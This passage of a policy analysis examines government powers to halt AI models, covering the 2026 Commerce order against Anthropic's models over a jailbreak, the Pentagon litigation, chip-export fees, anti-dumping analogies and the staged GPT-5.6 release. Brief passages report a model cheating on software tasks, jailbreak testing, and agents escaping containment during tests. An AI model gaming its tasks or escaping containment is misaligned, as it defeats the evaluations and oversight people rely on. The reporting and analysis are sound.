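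A third explanation, reported by Semafor, is that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would fit Lutnick's letter, which, according to Reuters, mentioned the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such evaluations were the job of CAISI rather than his own bureau.

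### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Many observers suspected another motive because the government had already punished Anthropic that year. The Pentagon had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

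On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. That label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply its models under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed within days.

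Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials prepared one business day after Hegseth announced his decision. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might interfere with its models during a military operation, but it later conceded that the company had no access that would let it do so. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new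 contract.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in the case about the other law, ruling two to one that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. The majority considered the designation reasonable because an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, according to New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

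For now, then, one designation remains in force. Lin's ruling blocks the other, along with the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The litigation also indicates how quickly courts can correct a mistaken restriction. Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures within three weeks, but her full ruling took more than five months. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, reasoning that the financial harm to one company was relatively contained and that the country was in an active military conflict. The June order lasted only 18 days, so even a judge as quick as Lin might not have blocked it before Commerce lifted it.

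### Why the halt cost so little

Commerce avoided almost all the burdens of imposing a restriction. It needed no inspectors or technical controls, because Anthropic hosted the models and switched them off under threat of prosecution. Its legal authority, though doubtful, was ready to use, and Amazon supplied the initial evidence. Commerce could send the letter without giving public reasons or getting another department's consent. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the economic loss.

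Hosting was essential, because the same letter would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights.

The case therefore supports the critics' claim that officials will readily use a power that is easy to use. But it doesn't show that building enforcement capacity is what makes a power easy to use, since the government had no purpose-built system for halting AI. Refusing to build one would mainly help companies that release their models' weights, because restricting those models would require chip tracking and data-centre controls that governments have yet to build.

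Supporters of preparation could add that the improvised tool was broader than necessary. The stated worry was foreign military intelligence, yet the order cut off allied governments, foreign researchers in the United States and, in practice, every American user. A purpose-built law might have let officials order Anthropic to repair the flaw within a week, or it might equally have given them a faster way to shut down the whole model. The June order was so broad because of how Lutnick wrote it and because Anthropic could not sort its users, and better equipment would have solved only the sorting problem.

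### Whether a slower procedure would have prevented it

A formal review by several departments, with public notice, would almost certainly have prevented an order on 12 June, but the models might still have been withdrawn. Officials had already tried persuasion, and Hegseth had shown in February that the administration would consider using the Defense Production Act. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of a new model after discussions with the government, without being ordered to. If formal powers are slow, officials may rely more on private pressure, which leaves courts and legislators less to examine.

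A delay of a few days might have been more useful than one of several months. Over a weekend, CAISI could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several rival models, then tried the technique on harder tasks. The case for a worldwide withdrawal would have been weak if the rivals had done as well as Fable 5. If the jailbreak had unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, the case would have been much stronger, and Anthropic would have found it hard to object.

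Waiting would have left the model, which had already been public for three days, available for a few more. The added risk seems modest, unless officials had reason to think that attackers were about to use the jailbreak. Sacks's description of a usable cyberweapon suggests that some officials may have feared this.

Officials needed a standard for judging the result as well as time. Nobody had settled in advance how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a halt, or whether it mattered that other models could do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's technique would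 score very low on the first criterion. A government using such a scale could still have ordered a halt, but it would have had to explain why.

### What the quick reversal shows

The order ended after 18 days, which counts against the fear that restrictions always outlast their reasons, but the circumstances favoured a quick end. The developer was large, cooperative and preparing to sell shares to the public, which a long dispute with the government would have endangered. The government also had reason to hurry because, as Rozenshtein noted at the time, a prolonged ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. A small or foreign company might have waited much longer.

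The reversal also doesn't prove that the order was a mistake, because the same events would have followed whether the flaw was serious or trivial. Anthropic may have fixed a serious flaw and the government then kept its word, or the flaw may have been trivial and the new classifier let both sides back down without embarrassment.

The government gained influence from the dispute. It had restricted two models over one flaw, but it obtained commitments that also cover future models. It can also reimpose the restriction without a new law. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A researcher who counted only the 18 days would miss this effect.

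Members of both parties objected to the method. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised the use of private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement before examining the bureau's policies. Five members of the US Senate (2026) wrote to the administration on 3 August that even justified interventions can do harm when the process is opaque and unpredictable. They asked for a way to appeal restrictions and for the criteria for imposing and lifting them, and they wanted Congress to write a statute.

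### Premature, political or neither

Whether the halt was premature depends on what officials knew on 12 June. Anthropic's later tests suggest that Amazon's report was too weak to justify the order by itself. Officials may also have had a classified assessment or intelligence about Chinese access, but the public record does not show how good either was. The House members asked for the technical evaluations and the names of the people who carried them out, and asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Answers to these requests would do more to settle whether the halt was premature than further argument about the jailbreak.

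The political question is harder, because officials could have feared the flaw and also been glad to act against Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Lin found that part of the same administration had invented a security rationale a few months earlier. But a different department issued the June order under a different law, and the appeals court saw no retaliation even in the earlier case. Commerce also restored the models quickly. In September, Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He could have meant that the company had improved its security or that it had stopped resisting the president.

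In June 2026, no other developer had a model with similar abilities and a similar flaw, so the most useful comparison is not possible. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

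## Protectionist and commercial use of AI restrictions

A government that halts an AI model for safety reasons also changes who makes money. Halting one company's model sends its customers to rivals, and banning foreign models sends their customers to domestic companies. A government can also require a licence and then grant it in return for payment. A sincere safety restriction and a protectionist one can have the same effect on the market, so the effect alone is weak evidence of the motive.

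### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same rule. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* retells the story behind the name. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed liquor illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Legislators might not have passed the ban just to protect bootleggers' profits, but the Baptists gave them a moral reason to pass it.

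Yandle observed regulation as a government economist and concluded, in a passage that Cafe Hayek (2025) quotes, that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition and technological change. A carefully designed rule can do this while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

A ban on releasing model weights could attract a coalition of safety researchers and companies that sell access to closed models. The researchers might support it because nobody can recall weights once they are public, and the companies because free models undercut their prices. The companies' support would be a reason to check the rule for exemptions and thresholds that favor them, but it wouldn't make the researchers wrong.

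*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies Yandle's theory to several US administrations. It finds the pattern in all of them, but also finds that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations. A company seeking a restriction on a rival might therefore warn one government about extinction and another about China.

### How anti-dumping law made protection cheap to request

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades in anti-dumping law. A company "dumps" a product when it sells the product abroad for less than it charges at home, or for less than the product costs to make. If this injures an industry in the importing country, that country may add a duty to make up the difference. A company in that industry that wants protection can petition under this standing procedure instead of persuading a legislature to raise a tariff.

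*Measuring Industry-Specific Protection* (Staiger and Wolak, 1994) examined US cases from 1980 to 1985, which normally took ten to fourteen months. The International Trade Commission first decided whether the imports seemed to be injuring the industry, relying mainly on the petitioner's information, and found that they did for 86 percent of products. The Commerce Department then made a preliminary finding about prices, which favoured the petitioner for 93 percent of the remaining products.

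The later stages were harder for petitioners. Of every 100 products investigated, about 30 ended up with duties, while petitions on about 18 were rejected in final decisions. Petitioners withdrew their petitions on about 36, usually after the two sides had agreed on prices.

Imports fell well before any final decision. Once the Commerce Department made a preliminary finding of dumping, importers had to post a deposit or bond and risked owing duty on everything they bought from then on. Staiger and Wolak estimate that imports then fell about as much as they did under actual duties. Because this finding came some months into a case, during the investigation a petitioner could expect roughly half the protection that duties from the first day would have given, and it kept that benefit even if it lost the case.

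Some industries seem to have filed for this benefit alone. Staiger and Wolak call them "process filers", and call those that hope to win duties "outcome filers". Process filers petitioned when their factories had spare capacity, whether or not they showed other signs of injury, and competing imports dropped as soon as they filed. They were more common among large, unionised industries facing strong import competition, probably because such industries can more easily share the cost of a case. Most industries behaved like outcome filers, and the evidence is indirect because nobody can observe why a company files.

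Most countries now have anti-dumping laws, Blonigen and Prusa write in *Dumping and Antidumping Duties*. In an earlier review, *Antidumping*, they called anti-dumping the most serious impediment to international trade. *Anti-dumping Initiations by Reporting Member*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) table, lists 7,295 investigations between 1995 and June 2025, including 1,297 by India and 1,018 by the United States. Use has fluctuated, with governments opening 160 cases in 1995, 372 in 2001, 89 in 2022 and 368 in 2024.

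Comparing those cases with the measures in *Anti-dumping Sectoral Distribution of Measures by Reporting Member* suggests that 89 percent of anti-dumping cases led to duties or other measures for China, 72 percent for Argentina and 44 percent for Australia. These rates are approximate because some recent cases were still open.

Unlike a safety power, anti-dumping law exists to protect domestic producers, and injury to them is a legal condition for a duty. An AI regulator would have to find a danger, and a competitor's lost sales could not establish one. These studies also don't compare the number of petitions before and after filing became cheaper, so they can't show how much of the growth was due to the lower cost. Trade agreements were also lowering ordinary tariffs, which gave companies another reason to seek anti-dumping duties.

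How the procedure works is more relevant to AI. If a regulator opened formal investigations based on a rival's evidence, the company under investigation could lose business before anyone had decided whether its model was dangerous. Few companies would build a product on a model that might become unavailable next month. A three-day review would do much less of this damage than a year-long one.

### Selling exceptions to the chip controls

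The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, arguing that the chips could give Chinese companies and the Chinese government the computing power for advanced AI and military uses. Since 2025 it has also charged for exceptions to these restrictions.

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling China its H20 chip, which is less powerful than its best models. The administration reversed the ban after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the United States should not risk its security to raise revenue.

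The administration went further in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Caixin Global (2025) reported that sales were allowed on the condition that national security remained protected and the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told members of Congress a year later that Trump had asked for 50 percent, Huang had offered 15, and Trump had then decided on 25.

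The government collects the money through a 25 percent tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia owes the tariff when those bound for China first enter the United States, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain the detour. The detour also lets officials inspect the chips, which was a condition of the first licence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

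Some of the licence terms are more likely to reduce the danger than others. Inspecting chips and vetting customers might keep some chips away from the Chinese military. The payment can do that only by making the chips more expensive, because a chip is just as useful to a military laboratory after Nvidia has paid. There is also reason to doubt the vetting. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released files showing that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s. The committee said that the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.

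A security argument for selling the chips is that Chinese companies that depend on American technology have less reason to build their own. If this is right, it justifies the sales but not the fee.

Selling exceptions can also lead to too few restrictions, though critics of ready enforcement capacity worry mainly about too many. In the earlier worked example, an unbiased official with ready capacity had a threshold of 0.12 and halted 20 systems, for a total gain of 360. Suppose each developer now offers the government a payment worth 25 not to halt its system, and the official counts the lost payment as a cost of halting. The threshold rises to (2 + 10 + 25)/100, or 0.37. The official no longer orders the 15 halts in the middle group, and the gain from halts falls to 240. The payments don't make up the difference, because they only move money from developers to the government.

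An official who wants such payments also has a reason to threaten halts over weak alarms, since only a company that expects a restriction will pay to avoid it. The H20 chip ban shows how this could work, because the government first blocked sales and then charged for allowing them again. Officials may still have imposed the ban for sincere security reasons.

Trump has also said he thought about having the government take a stake in Nvidia. As a shareholder, the government would profit from approving Nvidia's exports and could profit from restricting Nvidia's competitors.

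So far the scheme has produced less trade than the approvals suggest. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A 25% share of that would be about $600 million. In November, however, Nvidia said without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping the products and had no current plans to resume.

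Meanwhile the Commerce Department has tightened another part of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on renting advanced chips through data centres in third countries, a practice that could let Chinese companies avoid the limits on buying them. The rule could push some of those companies towards licensed chips, on which the government collects its 25 percent. But the rule closes a real gap in the controls, so the possible revenue is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

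### Beijing's limits on the same chips

China has also put up barriers. In 2025 Beijing warned Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip because of security concerns, and by August Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop making it, according to *Trump Lets Nvidia Sell H200 Chips to China for 25% Revenue Cut*, a blog post by the technology vendor Introl. If so, the 15 percent deal soon had few sales left to cover.

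China then allowed H200 imports only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. By early November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

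Reuters attributes the import limits to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. This is partly a security aim, since a country that relies on a rival's chips can lose access to them with little warning, as Chinese companies did in April 2025. It is also industrial policy. Chinese chipmakers have taken over much of the domestic market, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. A government worried only about hidden flaws could have tested the chips and allowed in those that passed.

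American plans to build kill switches into chips could strengthen Beijing's case. If the US government could disable an H200 remotely, any foreign government would have a good security reason to refuse it, and refusing it would benefit that country's own chipmakers. Enforcement capacity in one country could therefore make protectionism easier to defend in another.

### Bans on Chinese models

Restrictions on Chinese models range from bans on official devices, such as Australia's February 2025 ban on DeepSeek, to Italy's order that DeepSeek stop processing the data of anyone in the country. A ban on official devices serves a specific security purpose, keeping government data off foreign servers. It affects a small share of the market, so it does little for competitors.

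Italy's order against DeepSeek applied to ordinary users, so it helped DeepSeek's rivals more than a narrower restriction would have. The regulator cited data protection, and the case for a protectionist motive is weak. Italian developers had little to gain because the leading alternatives were American, and the same regulator had halted ChatGPT two years earlier. A similar ban in the United States would deserve more suspicion because American companies are the main competitors of Chinese AI companies.

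Whether a government also bans local copies of a model could help distinguish concern about data from protectionism. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a company can run the model on its own computers without sending any data to China. A government worried about data transfers can allow these copies. If it bans them, it needs a different reason, such as evidence that the weights contain a hidden flaw. Such a ban would also give domestic developers much more protection, because it would remove a free competitor as well as a foreign service.

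### Who gained from the June 2026 order

When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the strongest publicly available model. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reports that Fable 5 solved 80.3 percent of the real software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5. Developers who had been trying out Fable 5 had to go back to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's older models.

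This doesn't show that officials wanted to help OpenAI. Any halt on the best model, even a justified one, makes the second-best model the best available. OpenAI also limited the release of its own new model before the 18 days ended, and Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money from a long shutdown.

Records of who asked for the order and what they wanted would be stronger evidence. The order would look more like the result of an anti-dumping petition if several of the companies that called officials around the same time as Amazon sold competing models and pressed for a complete withdrawal when a repair would have been enough. Calls from customers worried about their own networks would weaken that comparison.

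### Whether a dedicated power would add to the misuse

Supporters of ready enforcement capacity can reply that the US government charged for chip licences without any power designed for AI safety. But a new power would displace this kind of misuse only if it replaced the older powers, and in trade policy, governments show little sign of giving up one instrument when they gain another. The WTO found that import measures covered 19.7 percent of world imports by October 2025, up from 12.6 percent in 2024, largely because of new tariffs. Over the same period, governments opened 32.3 anti-dumping and similar investigations a month, compared with 37.3 in 2024. The new tariffs may have displaced a few investigations, but most of the old activity continued. One year is weak evidence, particularly because the number of investigations varies so much anyway.

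A dedicated power to halt AI would add little to the control of chip sales to China, where the government can already refuse a licence or charge for one. It could add more at home, because export controls need some foreign connection, while a general power to halt AI could directly stop an American company from serving American customers. That would make it more useful than export controls to the company's domestic rivals.

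A safety statute could also prevent some commercial uses of AI restrictions that current arrangements allow. It could forbid the government to accept money for lifting a restriction and require it to disclose which companies had asked for a restriction. These rules would protect companies from misuse of the new power, but officials could still charge for exceptions under export law unless Congress changed that law too.

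## How an unused power can make developers more careful

Supporters of ready enforcement capacity hope that developers will take more care because a government could halt their models. This effect is hard to measure, because when the threat works, the government issues no orders that could be counted.

### When a threat gives a reason for care

Suppose a halt would cost a developer $100 million. The developer estimates the chance of a halt at 20 percent if it carries on as usual and 5 percent if it takes extra precautions. The precautions would save it an expected $15 million, so it will take them if they cost less than that.

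This works only if the developer believes that officials can and will order the halt. If officials have too few staff to investigate, the chance of a halt might be 2 percent instead of 20, and no precaution would be worth more than $2 million. The developer also has to know what would trigger a halt, or it can't tell which precautions would help.

The threat makes developers more careful only if good conduct also lowers the chance of a halt. If officials halt their critics' models however safe those models are, a critic faces the same 20 percent chance with or without precautions, and making the halt more damaging wouldn't give it more reason to take them. Political misuse of the power therefore also weakens its threat effect.

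Companies can reduce the risk of a halt in other ways too. Suppose the precautions cost $12 million, while regular meetings with officials cost $1 million and cut the chance of a halt to 8 percent. The developer's total expected cost would be $17 million with the precautions and $9 million with the meetings, so it would choose the meetings. The threat of a halt would then make the developer more deferential to officials but leave the model as dangerous as before.

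### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explain how a severe sanction can influence companies even when regulators don't use it. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, by persuading companies to comply. If persuasion fails, they send a warning letter, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones. At the top, they suspend a company's licence and finally revoke it. When the company starts to cooperate, regulators move back down.

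On this account, persuasion works because the company knows that repeated refusal leads to harsher sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite call this kind of regulator a "benign big gun". A regulator whose only sanction is drastic is in a weaker position, because the company knows it can't plausibly be closed over a late report.

A kill switch without milder sanctions would do little to deter most misconduct. A government would also need reporting duties, inspections and moderate fines to keep developers careful from day to day.

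The pyramid depends on regulators who are willing to escalate. Officials who have grown close to an industry may never move beyond persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations, so that an outsider could object.

### Threat effects in other industries

Sara Ellison and Catherine Wolfram (2006) studied American drug companies in the early 1990s, when President Clinton's plans for health care reform raised the prospect of price regulation. Companies that were more vulnerable to such regulation were more likely to try to forestall it by coordinating on limited percentage price increases. Congress never passed the reform. Comparing companies within one industry helps to separate the effect of the threat from that of general economic conditions, which affected all of them.

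Companies limited increases in existing prices, but they could still charge a high price for a new drug. The threat therefore mainly affected the price increases that politicians were watching.

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) measured how fines for water pollution affected American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from the regulator's tougher reputation, which also influenced mills it had not fined. Sanctions without a financial penalty had no detectable effect.

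These mills changed their behaviour because the regulator had used its power on somebody else, so a threat may need occasional use to stay believable. Paper mills also had permits that stated how much they could discharge, so they knew exactly what would get them fined, which AI developers rarely know.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, OpenAI was about to release three GPT-5.6 models when the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to limit the release at first to a few government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The news came 13 days after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

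OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

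OpenAI complied, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. The company accepted the limits as the surest route to a wider release within weeks.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release its models. A White House official disputed this, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July.

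The official was right about the law, since OpenAI had received no order and could have gone ahead on 26 June. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two models within hours, and Commerce could presumably have sent it a similar letter. The threat doesn't explain everything. Axios' source said OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order. Altman also told staff at the outset that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, which is what happened.

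The request took the government even less effort than the Anthropic order, because officials didn't have to find a legal basis or prepare for a lawsuit.

### Whether GPT-5.6 became safer

OpenAI published one system card (its report on a model's risks and safeguards) at the start of the preview and another at the general release. The measurements that appear in both barely differ.

| Measure | 26 June | 9 July |
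|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests that Sol itself handled safely | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| High-risk cybersecurity test cases that the monitoring system flagged | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Computing time spent on automated searches for jailbreaks | over 700,000 GPU hours | over 700,000 GPU hours |
| Success rate of the best jailbreak from those searches, after repairs | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI may have reprinted some of the June results without repeating the tests. Still, the table suggests that the model itself changed little and that much of the safety work described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) was complete before the preview began.

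The model's safeguards did become stricter, or at least OpenAI described them that way for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It doesn't compare them with the preview's safeguards, so the preview's contribution is unclear. It also warns that the stricter blocking interferes with harmless work, and OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. The figures don't show how much of the increase comes from catching more attacks and how much from stopping more legitimate requests.

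The July card also describes more outside testing. Four private organisations spent over a month looking for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many kinds of forbidden request). OpenAI dealt with all their findings before the launch. Their access began on 3 June, three weeks before the news of the government's request, so the request didn't cause the testing, though it may have given the testers more time.

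Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones. GPT-5.6 went on sale despite that expectation, only weeks after the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models over a jailbreak. The cases differ, since OpenAI had addressed the known attacks before launch and the testers had much more information than an ordinary attacker. Even so, officials do not seem to have applied one public standard to both companies.

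Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but named none of them. Altman also called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

It isn't clear how much testing the government did. Axios and Quartz report that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the model. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote around the end of June that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute over the two companies' models (quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*). Both accounts could be true if CAISI resumed work in time for the final tests. OpenAI mentions the British institute and the private testers in its account of outside safeguard tests, but not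 CAISI.

Other parts of the episode had more to do with relations with officials than with the model. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and Altman dealt directly with the commerce and treasury secretaries. Quartz reports that he was also still discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI, though there is no evidence that this affected the release. Vetting the first customers did limit who could misuse the model, but only for 13 days.

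The review also concentrated mostly on the danger of customers using GPT-5.6 for hacking. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a different problem in its assessment of Sol, published on the day the preview began. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR had caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. A review of the public release also gave OpenAI little extra reason to strengthen the containment of its internal tests, and that containment failed in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

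The public evidence therefore suggests that safety improved slightly and, more clearly, that deference increased. A list of the concerns officials raised, with OpenAI's response to each, could change that judgement in either direction.

### The European Union's unused powers

The European Commission has a more complete pyramid. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and the Commission can fine providers and restrict or recall their models. By early December, the Commission had used only the lower levels.

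Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, describes the AI Office's supervision before August as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests showed that the office expected providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or met the same requirements in another way. Providers of the riskiest models received additional questions.

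On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

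*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about how they contain and test their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month.

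The companies supplied the voluntary documents before the office formally demanded anything, which is some evidence of a threat effect. The effect was limited, though, because the companies left out information that the office wanted. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had earlier offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, before such access was compulsory. Anthropic may have been responding to the coming powers, but it was also giving Mythos to other organisations for defensive work.

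Cooperation seems to lower the chance of a formal request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This gives companies a reason to talk to the AI Office, but whether it also gives them a reason to build safer models depends on what the office asks for in those talks.

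The threat has two other weaknesses. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so developers may doubt that it could build a case for a recall. Constantin also reports that lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, a developer whose agents escape during a test has little to fear from the Act, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. A successful investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would strengthen the threat against every other developer, much as one fine did among the paper mills.

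### The debate on agency threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended informal pressure of this kind in *Agency Threats* (2011). When an industry is changing quickly, he argued, an agency that writes a formal rule may lock in a mistake for years, while an agency that does nothing may let serious harm develop. A warning lets the agency influence companies while it is still learning, and is easier to drop than a rule is to repeal. GPT-5.6 fits this argument well because in June 2026 the government had no settled method for judging a model's hacking abilities, and a binding rule written that month would probably have needed changing by the autumn.

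Jerry Brito replied in a 2014 article on agency threats and the rule of law that threats let agencies escape legal review. An agency that makes a rule has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the result in court. If a company gives in to a threat, the agency may have nothing to defend. The company could refuse and wait for a formal order it can challenge, but a developer that did so might lose its best model for months.

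The White House's statement about GPT-5.6 shows how this could happen. If officials granted no permission, a customer left off the list of partners had no refusal to appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the wider pattern a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan.

Part of Brito's objection doesn't apply to the European procedure. Under a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, companies can see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings in writing before it fines them. These rights don't cover the informal dialogue that comes first, when the threat of enforcement may have most of its effect.

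Wu's argument is strongest for a short period of uncertainty, after which an agency can replace its threats with rules. The United States has only partly made that change. By September 2026, the administration had a framework for reviewing advanced models before release and had used it on OpenAI's next model, Astra. Altman stressed that the review was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Companies that take part may learn what officials object to, but a newcomer would have to guess which precautions to take.

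## How an unused power can make developers hurry, hide or hold back

A developer that fears a halt may take more care, but it may also act before a restriction arrives, publish less about what its models can do, invest less, move abroad, or make a halt so disruptive that officials hesitate to order one. Economists have measured hurrying and lost investment in other industries, but most of the evidence for AI so far consists of predictions.

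### Acting before a restriction arrives

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from harming a protected species or damaging its habitat. One such species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, nests in old pines. Once a colony settles in a forest, the owner may have to leave the trees standing. In the mid-1990s, that cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner without woodpeckers can cut every tree, so they have a reason to do it before any birds arrive.

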